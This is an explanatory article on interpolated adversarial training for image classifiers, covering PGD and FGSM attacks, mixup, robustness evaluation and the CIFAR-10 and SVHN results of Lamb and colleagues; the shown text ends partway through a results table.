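# Interpolated adversarial training: how mixing adversarial examples affects accuracy, robustness and decision boundaries

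## What are PGD attacks and PGD training, and what does the training cost?

Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) trains image classifiers to keep the same answer when an image is changed slightly to fool them. Alex Lamb, Vikas Verma, Juho Kannala and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2019, and *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2022) is the fuller journal account. IAT combines two older techniques: adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, and IAT is meant to recover most of the lost accuracy.

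### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most likely class. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an image with a known label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

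Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the set of points where these regions meet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the boundary is usually far from a typical image in a random direction, so it takes a lot of noise to reach, but very close to virtually any image in some direction. An adversarial example is an image that someone has pushed just across the boundary in such a direction, so that the network assigns it a different label even though a person sees no difference.

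Researchers usually cap how much an attack may change any one pixel value, and call the cap epsilon (ε). With pixel values from 0 to 255, an epsilon of 8 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8, so the allowed images fill a box around the original. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack with a given epsilon.

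### From one step to many

Such tiny changes can do so much damage because there are so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a score that is simply a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. If every pixel moves by epsilon in the direction of its own weight, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. The change to each pixel stays small while the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Random changes mostly cancel out. The three researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and from this they derived a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

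x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a simple linear classifier had 98.4% accuracy on clean images and 1% on images altered by FGSM with an epsilon of a quarter of the pixel range.

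For a linear classifier FGSM finds the worst image in the box. A network's loss curves, though, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is how far each pixel moves per step. The number in the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20. If a step moves the image outside the box, the projection Π returns it by clipping any pixel more than epsilon from its original value back to the limit. The attack often starts from a random point in the box.

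Suppose an image has two pixels, with values (100, 150), and a classifier computes the score 0.5 × (first pixel) − 0.3 × (second pixel) + 1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The image is a cat, and its score is 50 − 45 + 1 = 6. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are −1 for the first pixel and +1 for the second. Epsilon is 8, the step size is 2, and the attack starts from the random point (93, 155), where the score is 1 and the classification is still "cat". A step moves the image to (91, 157). The first pixel is now 9 away from its original value, which is more than epsilon, so the projection moves it back to 92. The second pixel is only 7 away, so it stays at 157. At (92, 157) the score is 46 − 47.1 + 1 = −0.1, and the classification changes to "dog".

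One more step reaches the corner of the box, (92, 158), where the score is −0.4, the lowest for any allowed image. FGSM would have reached the same corner from the original image in one step because this classifier is linear. In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change along the way, and when they do, the extra gradient computations are worthwhile.

### Training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues already used their attack for training, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in a general form. They defined the goal as the weights θ that solve

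min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes δ, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose weights that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss is low for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it, whatever method an attacker uses.

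Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD training approximates it. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, which adds seven gradient computations to every update. Danskin's theorem says that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

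The inner problem has many local maxima, so a more serious worry was that an attack would keep getting stuck in poor ones and prepare the network only for weak attacks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima for each image were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better adversarial examples, and called PGD a "universal" attack of that class. The evidence was experimental and did not rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

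At larger epsilons, networks trained on FGSM images instead of PGD images overfitted to that narrow set and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, because a boundary that has to stay outside a whole box around each image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images themselves.

### How far to trust a PGD score

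If PGD is about the strongest attack of its kind, it can be used to test networks as well as to train them, and for several years most papers used it for both. PGD training stood out because it held up against other researchers' attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, and kept 47% accuracy at an epsilon of about 8.

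Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust only because attacks that follow its gradients fail to find adversarial examples that still exist within the allowed perturbations. Typical signs are that a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one, or that an attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can quite easily overestimate a network's robustness. Its results depend heavily on the choice of a fixed step size, and extra steps soon stop helping. When a network assigns almost all of the probability to one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. At an epsilon of about 8, one CIFAR-10 defence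 kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved version of PGD that used this loss, but 40.22% against a broader set of attacks.

That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one that uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. Of 49 published models without random components, 13 scored more than ten percentage points below their reported robust accuracy. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% at epsilon 8, so most of its robustness was real. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models,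 according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### The cost in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network was a residual network, a common image architecture, with layers ten times the usual width. Its accuracy on clean (unattacked) images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. The PGD-trained network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at epsilon 8, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Lamb and colleagues attribute a larger drop in clean accuracy, from 93.7% to 78.4%, to the same work, but those figures do not match the wide network. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8% with PGD training.

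Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for most of the comparisons; for the ten models with an exact match, the gap was 14.0 points. Both averages also include older and weaker defences. Still, researchers keep proposing ways to reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own method with nine others from the preceding five years.

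### Is the conflict unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which robustness provably conflicts with accuracy. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and *d* weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

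If *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

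No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. Suppose one has 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier is wrong on only 1%, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features against the strong one. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features to match the other class. The result is indistinguishable from a genuine member of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier mislabels it at least four times in five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to at most 19δ in this example, so 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76%. The limit comes from the distribution of the inputs, so more data doesn't raise it.

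Photographs may not resemble this toy problem. People recognise cats accurately and are not fooled when pixel values change by 8 in 255, which suggests that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from brittle features, which PGD training removes. They also found that clean accuracy drops even when the training batches include clean images alongside the attacked ones, as IAT's batches do.

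In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues described the conflict by splitting the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error comes from images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within epsilon of the decision boundary. A training method can then put more weight on one or the other, as their method, TRADES, does explicitly.

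A rival explanation is that there is too little training data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, pointed out that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 100% of its training images correctly, both clean and attacked. The network can therefore fit those images accurately and robustly, and the problem is generalizing to new ones. They illustrated this with a staircase-shaped function, which is flat around each whole number and jumps in between. Nearly all the data sit exactly on the whole numbers, where a straight line fits perfectly. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line and does well. Robust training has to make the function flat around every example, which produces a ragged staircase that is badly wrong elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the data cover every step, and robust training does better than ordinary training.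 When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary training shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that enough data would close it.

Part of that prediction has held up. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network with 500,000 extra unlabeled photographs, which an ordinarily trained network had labeled. PGD training then reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at epsilon 8, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% without the extra photographs. But they also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, to 96.4%, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

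More data does not always help. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models extra data widens the gap before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that the gap eventually closes against a weak attacker but persists, however much data there is, against one strong enough to change the true label. Experimental results also conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found on MNIST that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when data were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues saw no such loss on the full MNIST set and attributed the difference to how the networks were initialised.

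The data-shortage explanation has more direct support for CIFAR-10, since adding photographs recovered clean accuracy on real images, but it has not been shown to explain the whole gap. Lamb and colleagues leave room for both explanations. They hold that better training algorithms can shrink the gap substantially, and that it may be impossible to close on some datasets.

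## Why combine mixup with PGD training, and how is it done?

PGD training may reduce clean accuracy partly because it needs more images than ordinary training, and mixup can make more with little computation. Mixup raises clean accuracy but gives almost no robustness to PGD, so IAT trains the same network with both.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training networks on blends of two images instead of on single images. For two training images xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the blend and its label are

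x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Each label is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% ship has the label 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for ship. The cross-entropy loss on this blend is a weighted sum of two ordinary losses:

L = 0.7 × (−log p(cat)) + 0.3 × (−log p(ship))

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives cat a 70% probability and ship 30%, and it rises to 1.39 if the network gives cat 99% and ship 1%. Mixup therefore penalises confident predictions on images that lie between two classes, and trains the network to change its probabilities linearly from one training image to the other.

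Mixup draws the mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × (1 − λ)^(α−1). The parameter α controls how strongly the images mix. With α = 1, every weight is equally likely, so half of the draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75. With α = 2, nearly equal blends are more common, and 69% of the draws fall in that range. As α approaches 0, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, so each blend is almost a single image and mixup approaches ordinary training.

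Mixup takes a few lines of code, which shuffle a copy of each batch and take a weighted average of it with the original, image by image. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised the clean accuracy of a wide residual network (WideResNet28-10) from 96.2% to 97.3%, and on CIFAR-100 from 80.6% to 82.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using a smaller network, PreActResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.8% with ordinary training and 95.8% with mixup. When they blended the images but kept only the label of the image with the larger weight, accuracy was again 94.8%, so the gain depends on blending the labels too. Blending only images of the same class did not help either, and blends of three or more images were no better than blends of two.

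The best α varies between datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked well, and larger values made the network underfit its training data. On the CIFAR datasets, α = 1 worked well.

### Manifold Mixup

Averaging the pixels of a cat and a ship produces something like a double exposure, which looks like neither. The later layers of a network represent an image by more abstract features, and an average of those may be more meaningful. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, therefore moved the blending inside the network. Let gₖ be the part of the network up to layer k and fₖ the rest, so that the whole network computes fₖ(gₖ(x)). Manifold Mixup runs both images through the first part, blends the results, and passes the blend through the second part:

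prediction = fₖ( λgₖ(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)gₖ(xⱼ) )

The label is the same weighted average as in mixup. For every batch, the trainer picks a new λ and chooses a layer k from a list of eligible layers. Layer 0 is the input image, so Manifold Mixup is the same as mixup if layer 0 is the only eligible layer.

Blending in a hidden layer also lets the network resolve contradictory labels. Suppose one point lies halfway between a cat and a ship, and also lies 5% of the way from a second ship to a second cat. The mixup label for that point is 50% ship in one batch and 95% ship in another. If the blending is done on pixels, the network can't resolve the conflict, because the images are fixed. In a hidden layer, training can change the earlier weights and move the four representations until the labels agree. Verma and colleagues proved that with *d* classes, a hidden layer of at least *d* − 1 dimensions is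 enough to remove every such conflict, provided the network is flexible enough. The representations of each class then vary in fewer directions.

The proof assumes an idealised network, but the same flattening appeared in small networks trained on MNIST. Summing all the singular values except the largest measures how much the first hidden layer's representations of each class vary outside their main direction. This sum was 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup.

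The choice of layers eligible for blending affects clean accuracy. PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reached 96.7% when blending always took place at the input, and 95.2%, no better than ordinary training, when it always took place at the second hidden position. Choosing randomly among the input and the first two hidden positions gave 97.2%. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, blending at one fixed hidden layer also did worse than blending the images, and the deeper layers did worst. The benefit seems to come from varying the layer and keeping the input among the choices.

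In Manifold Mixup, the layers before the blend also need to learn from the blended examples. When Verma and colleagues blocked the gradients from reaching those layers, clean accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.7%, which is below mixup (96.2%) but above ordinary training (95.2%).

### Why mixup alone is no defence

The original mixup paper lists robustness to adversarial examples among the method's benefits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by attacking a 101-layer residual network on ImageNet with an epsilon of 4. Mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 9.3% to 24.8%. But it raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 0.4% under a version of FGSM with ten smaller steps, which is close to PGD-10. Mixup also raised accuracy from 42.7% to 59.1% against ten-step adversarial examples made for a different, ordinarily trained network, but an attacker who has the network itself would have no reason to use those.

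Lamb and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet28-10. The attacks in this table have an epsilon of 8, and the PGD steps have size 2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Manifold Mixup | 96.85% | 61.59% | 10.23% | 1.66% |

Mixup adds 24 points of accuracy under FGSM but less than one point under PGD-20. Most of the slight robustness it appears to have under PGD-7 disappears when the attack takes 13 more steps. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Manifold Mixup had 22.5% accuracy under PGD-7 and 5.2% under PGD-20 with the same network and epsilon.

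*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) separately tested mixup with a 50-layer residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, also at epsilon 8. Accuracy was 93.8% on clean images, 3.6% under PGD-10 and 3.1% under PGD-200. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class instead of any wrong class, accuracy was 1% or less.

On CIFAR-100, Lamb and colleagues report 20.0% accuracy under PGD-20 for an ordinarily trained WideResNet28-10, and only 6.2% for the same network trained with mixup. This is weak evidence that mixup makes robustness worse, because 20.0% is higher than an undefended network should reach. The ordinarily trained PreActResNet18 had 0.0% under the same attack. The attack may have failed on the ordinarily trained WideResNet28-10, for instance because the network's gradients were too small to follow.

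Mixup helps more against FGSM than against PGD. FGSM takes a single step, which raises the loss less when the network's gradients are smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured smaller gradients between training images in a network trained with mixup, and credited its robustness to this. But PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can still find a steep direction that the gradient at the starting point missed.

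Mixup does little about those other directions because all of its blends lie on straight lines towards other training images. Some blends are very close to the original, such as one of 98% cat and 2% ship, which differs from the cat photograph by at most about 5 in any pixel value and so is within an epsilon of 8. But an attacker can change the photograph in any combination of its 3,072 dimensions. For this reason, Verma and colleagues did not expect Manifold Mixup to resist unrestricted attacks, and they found no significant improvement against PGD.

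Their FGSM results show how misleading a one-step test can be. PreActResNet18 with Manifold Mixup had 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, which they listed beside the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training with a different network. PGD defeats Manifold Mixup almost completely, yet these figures alone make it look like the better defence.

### The IAT algorithm

PGD training covers every direction, but only within epsilon of each training image. Mixup covers the long stretches between images, but only along straight lines. IAT trains on both kinds of image at once. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

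1. Blend the clean images with one another, using mixup or Manifold Mixup, and compute the loss on the blends. This is the mixed clean loss, L_c.
2. Run PGD on the original, unblended images, each with its own label, to get one attacked image from each.
3. Blend the attacked images with one another, blend their original labels in the same proportions, and compute the loss. This is the mixed adversarial loss, L_a.
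4. Average the two losses and update the weights to lower the average.

If x̂ᵢ is the attacked version of xᵢ, and the blending takes place at the input, the losses are

L_c = average of ℓ( f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ )

L_a = average of ℓ( f(λx̂ᵢ + (1 − λ)x̂ⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ )

L = (L_c + L_a) / 2

Here f is the network, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the averages are over pairs of images and values of λ. IAT never blends a clean image with an attacked one.

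The attack comes before the blending, so PGD searches for the worst change to a single image with a single correct label, as in ordinary PGD training. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) instead uses PGD to search the space between images.

Mixup and PGD training are both limiting cases of IAT. If epsilon is 0, the attacked images are the same as the clean ones, the two losses have the same form, and IAT reduces to mixup. As α approaches 0, the blends become single images, and IAT reduces to PGD training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

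Lamb and colleagues' baseline used the same networks as IAT and also trained on both clean and attacked images, so the only difference between the two methods is the blending. If they had instead compared IAT with Mądry and colleagues' published figures, any difference could also have come from the clean images in IAT's batches or from the architecture, since Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images alone and used a slightly deeper network.

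The attack used during training has the same settings as in Mądry and colleagues' work, with 7 steps of size 2 and an epsilon of 8. The seven steps add up to 14, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit in four steps, leaving three in which it can move back. The algorithm would also run with FGSM in place of PGD, but FGSM training is known to be weak against attacks with many steps.

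The blending used α = 1 for mixup and α = 2 for Manifold Mixup, as the two original papers recommended. Manifold Mixup could blend at the input or at the output of either of the first two residual blocks, which are groups of layers in a residual network. WideResNet28-10 and PreActResNet18 trained for 200 passes through the training set, in batches of 64. Images were randomly cropped and, on the two CIFAR datasets, also randomly mirrored. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150.

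### What blending does to an attack

A made-up example shows how the third step changes the attacked images. Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the network predicts class A when the first pixel is brighter than the second and class B otherwise. The image (0.8, 0.2) belongs to class A and (0.3, 0.7) belongs to class B. With an epsilon of 0.1, the attack makes each image look more like the other class, changing the first to (0.7, 0.3) and the second to (0.4, 0.6).

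With λ = 0.7, the blend of the two attacked images is

0.7 × (0.7, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.61, 0.39)

and the blend of the two clean images is

0.7 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.65, 0.35)

Both blends have the same label, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. They differ by 0.04 in each pixel, although the attack changed every pixel of the original images by 0.1, because the changes to A and B had opposite signs and partly cancelled. For the first pixel, the difference is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.04.

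If the attack changes a pixel by δᵢ in one image and δⱼ in the other, the blend contains a change of λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ, which can never exceed epsilon. When both attacks move the pixel by the full epsilon in the same direction, the blend keeps the whole change. When they move it in opposite directions, the change shrinks to |2λ − 1| × epsilon, which is zero at λ = 0.5. In the opposite case, the remaining change averages half of epsilon when α = 1, which makes λ uniform, and three-eighths of epsilon when α = 2, because λ is more often close to 0.5.

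The example is close to a worst case, because it has two classes and the attacks on them point in exactly opposite directions. With ten classes, the attack on a cat may lead towards dog while the attack on a ship leads towards aeroplane, and those changes need not be opposite at every pixel. Some blends also keep most of the attack. With α = 1, one image has a weight above 0.9 in a fifth of draws, and then at least 80% of epsilon remains wherever both attacks moved a pixel by the full amount. With α = 2, about 6% of draws are that uneven.

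Pang and colleagues described a related effect, which they called perturbation shrinkage. Their method mixes images at test time instead of during training, combining the image to be classified with a series of random clean images and averaging the network's predictions. Because the second image is clean, the perturbation shrinks to exactly λ times its original size. In the two-pixel example, mixing the attacked image of class A with the clean image of class B would leave a change of 0.07 instead of 0.04.

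Shrinkage helps at test time, when the aim is to weaken an attack, but it could be harmful during training, because the network learns from smaller changes than it will face later. So it was not obvious that IAT would keep the robustness of PGD training, and Lamb and colleagues had to establish this by experiment.

### What IAT costs

Most of the computation in training goes into forward-backward passes, which run a batch through the network and then work backwards through the layers to compute gradients. Ordinary training takes one pass per update, and each PGD step adds another.

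| Training | Passes for the attack | Passes for the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or mixup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD training on attacked images only | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD training on clean and attacked images | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| IAT | 7 | 2 | 9 |

IAT therefore needs as many passes as the baseline of Lamb and colleagues, and one more than PGD training on attacked images alone. Blending adds only a weighted average of two batches, which takes very little time by comparison. Lamb and colleagues likewise describe their method as needing "no significant additional computation". They contrast it with an automated search for better network architectures, which also improved clean accuracy under PGD training but had to train 9,360 candidate networks for ten passes through the data each.

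IAT still takes much longer than ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with 7-step PGD. PGD training therefore took 6.9 times as long, slightly less than the factor of eight expected from its eight passes. IAT's additional pass for the clean images would add roughly 700 minutes on the same hardware.

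Their own method avoids most of this extra computation by using each backward pass twice, once to update the weights and once to update the attack. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so the attack still gets several steps. With eight repeats, the network reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% under PGD-20 at epsilon 8 in 785 minutes, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD training. IAT could not adopt this shortcut unchanged, because its weight updates compute gradients at blended images, while its attack must use gradients at the individual images.

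### The roles of PGD

PGD has three roles in this research. PGD-7 produces the attacked images used in IAT. PGD training without blending is the baseline for IAT. After training, PGD-7 and PGD-20 measure the robust accuracy of both. The names are easy to confuse because, in the results of Lamb and colleagues, "PGD (7 steps)" labels both a row, for a network trained against the attack, and a column, for any network tested with it.

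PGD still has this double use in the field, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Lamb and colleagues test IAT with attacks very similar to the one used to train it. Their PGD-7 test has the same number of steps, step size and epsilon as the training attack, and PGD-20 changes only the number of steps. A convincing test of IAT therefore also needs attacks that work differently, such as those in AutoAttack.

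## What did the original experiments find?

On CIFAR-10, IAT kept almost all of the robustness of PGD training, even though blending weakens many of the attacks that IAT trains on. Lamb and colleagues found that IAT recovered about three-quarters of the clean accuracy that their larger network had lost under PGD training, while accuracy under PGD-20 stayed at 45.1%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, clean accuracy also rose, but one version of IAT lost almost five points of robust accuracy.

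### The experiments and their baseline

The experiments used three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has a hundred classes, so it has a tenth as many images per class. SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images of the ten digits. Lamb and colleagues compared six ways of training WideResNet28-10 and the smaller PreActResNet18: ordinary training, mixup, Manifold Mixup, PGD training and IAT with either form of mixing. The attacks had an epsilon of 8 and full access to the network under test. Some of the paper's table captions have "WideResNet20-10", but the text has 28-10, the standard design.

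Half of the PGD-trained baseline's loss comes from clean images, as in IAT, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. IAT's robustness is therefore compared with that of a modified version of PGD training, which may be less robust than the original.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) provides one argument for splitting batches evenly between clean and attacked images. In its ImageNet experiments with a one-step attack and batches of 32, using more than 16 attacked images did not significantly improve accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by up to one more percentage point.

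Leaving out the clean images does improve robustness to PGD. Tsipras and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a half-clean mix and with attacked images alone. At epsilon 8, the mix gave 84.7% accuracy on clean images and 37.6% under PGD, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for attacked images alone. At epsilon 2, the two methods differed by less than one point on both measures.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found a much larger loss of robustness on ImageNet. They trained a 152-layer residual network against 30-step PGD with an epsilon of 16, then tested it with a 2,000-step attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy under this attack was 20.9% when half the images in each training batch were clean and 39.2% when all were attacked.

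They traced most of the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance across a batch. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so a single set of statistics suits neither. A network that kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image reached 38.3% despite training on both.

Lamb and colleagues' networks also use batch normalisation, so their baseline could have had the same problem, but its results don't suggest a large effect. The half-clean WideResNet28-10 had 87.7% accuracy on clean images and 45.1% under PGD-20, close to the 87.3% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

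### CIFAR-10 with the wide network

This table gives the main results, for WideResNet28-10. The last row is for a network from the automated architecture search, for comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| IAT with mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
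| IAT with Manifold Mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |
| Architecture search | 93.20% | 63.60% | 50.10% | – |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and IAT with mixup recovered 5.9 of them. Under the PGD-20 attack, the accuracies of IAT with mixup and PGD training differed by only 0.02 points. The reported spread was ±1.37 points for IAT and ±0.16 for PGD training, so IAT could be about a point better or worse.

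IAT's lead over PGD training shrinks as the attack gets stronger, as does the gain from mixup alone. When IAT uses mixup, its lead is 8.0 points under FGSM and 1.1 under PGD-7, and there is no lead under PGD-20. The FGSM results are therefore poor evidence that IAT adds robustness.

The network from the architecture search does about as well as IAT on all three measures available for it, but finding it took far more computation.

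### What "178% to 45%" means

Lamb and colleagues summarise the gain as a fall from 178% to 45%. These are relative increases in the number of errors on clean images. Of the 10,000 test images, the ordinarily trained network misclassifies 443, the PGD-trained network 1,232, and the network trained by IAT with mixup 645:

(1,232 − 443) / 443 = 178%

(645 − 443) / 443 = 46%

The abstract gives the second figure as 45.5%, and the text shortens it to 45%. The relative increases are large because the ordinary network makes few errors. Accuracy falls by 7.9 points with PGD training and 2.0 points with IAT.

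The comparison also slightly overstates how much of the lost accuracy IAT recovers, because mixup improves clean accuracy even without adversarial training. The wide network trained with mixup alone misclassifies only 325 clean images. Relative to that network, IAT increases errors by 98%, rather than 45%, and lowers accuracy by 3.2 points. That is still less than half of the 7.9 points lost to adversarial training without blending.

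### The smaller network and SVHN

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Ordinary | 94.12% | 21.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| | PGD training | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |
| | IAT with mixup | 89.88% | 59.29% | 44.57% | 38.38% |
| | IAT with Manifold Mixup | 89.70% | 57.52% | 44.22% | 38.20% |
| SVHN, WideResNet28-10 | Ordinary | 96.93% | 60.64% | 6.00% | 1.41% |
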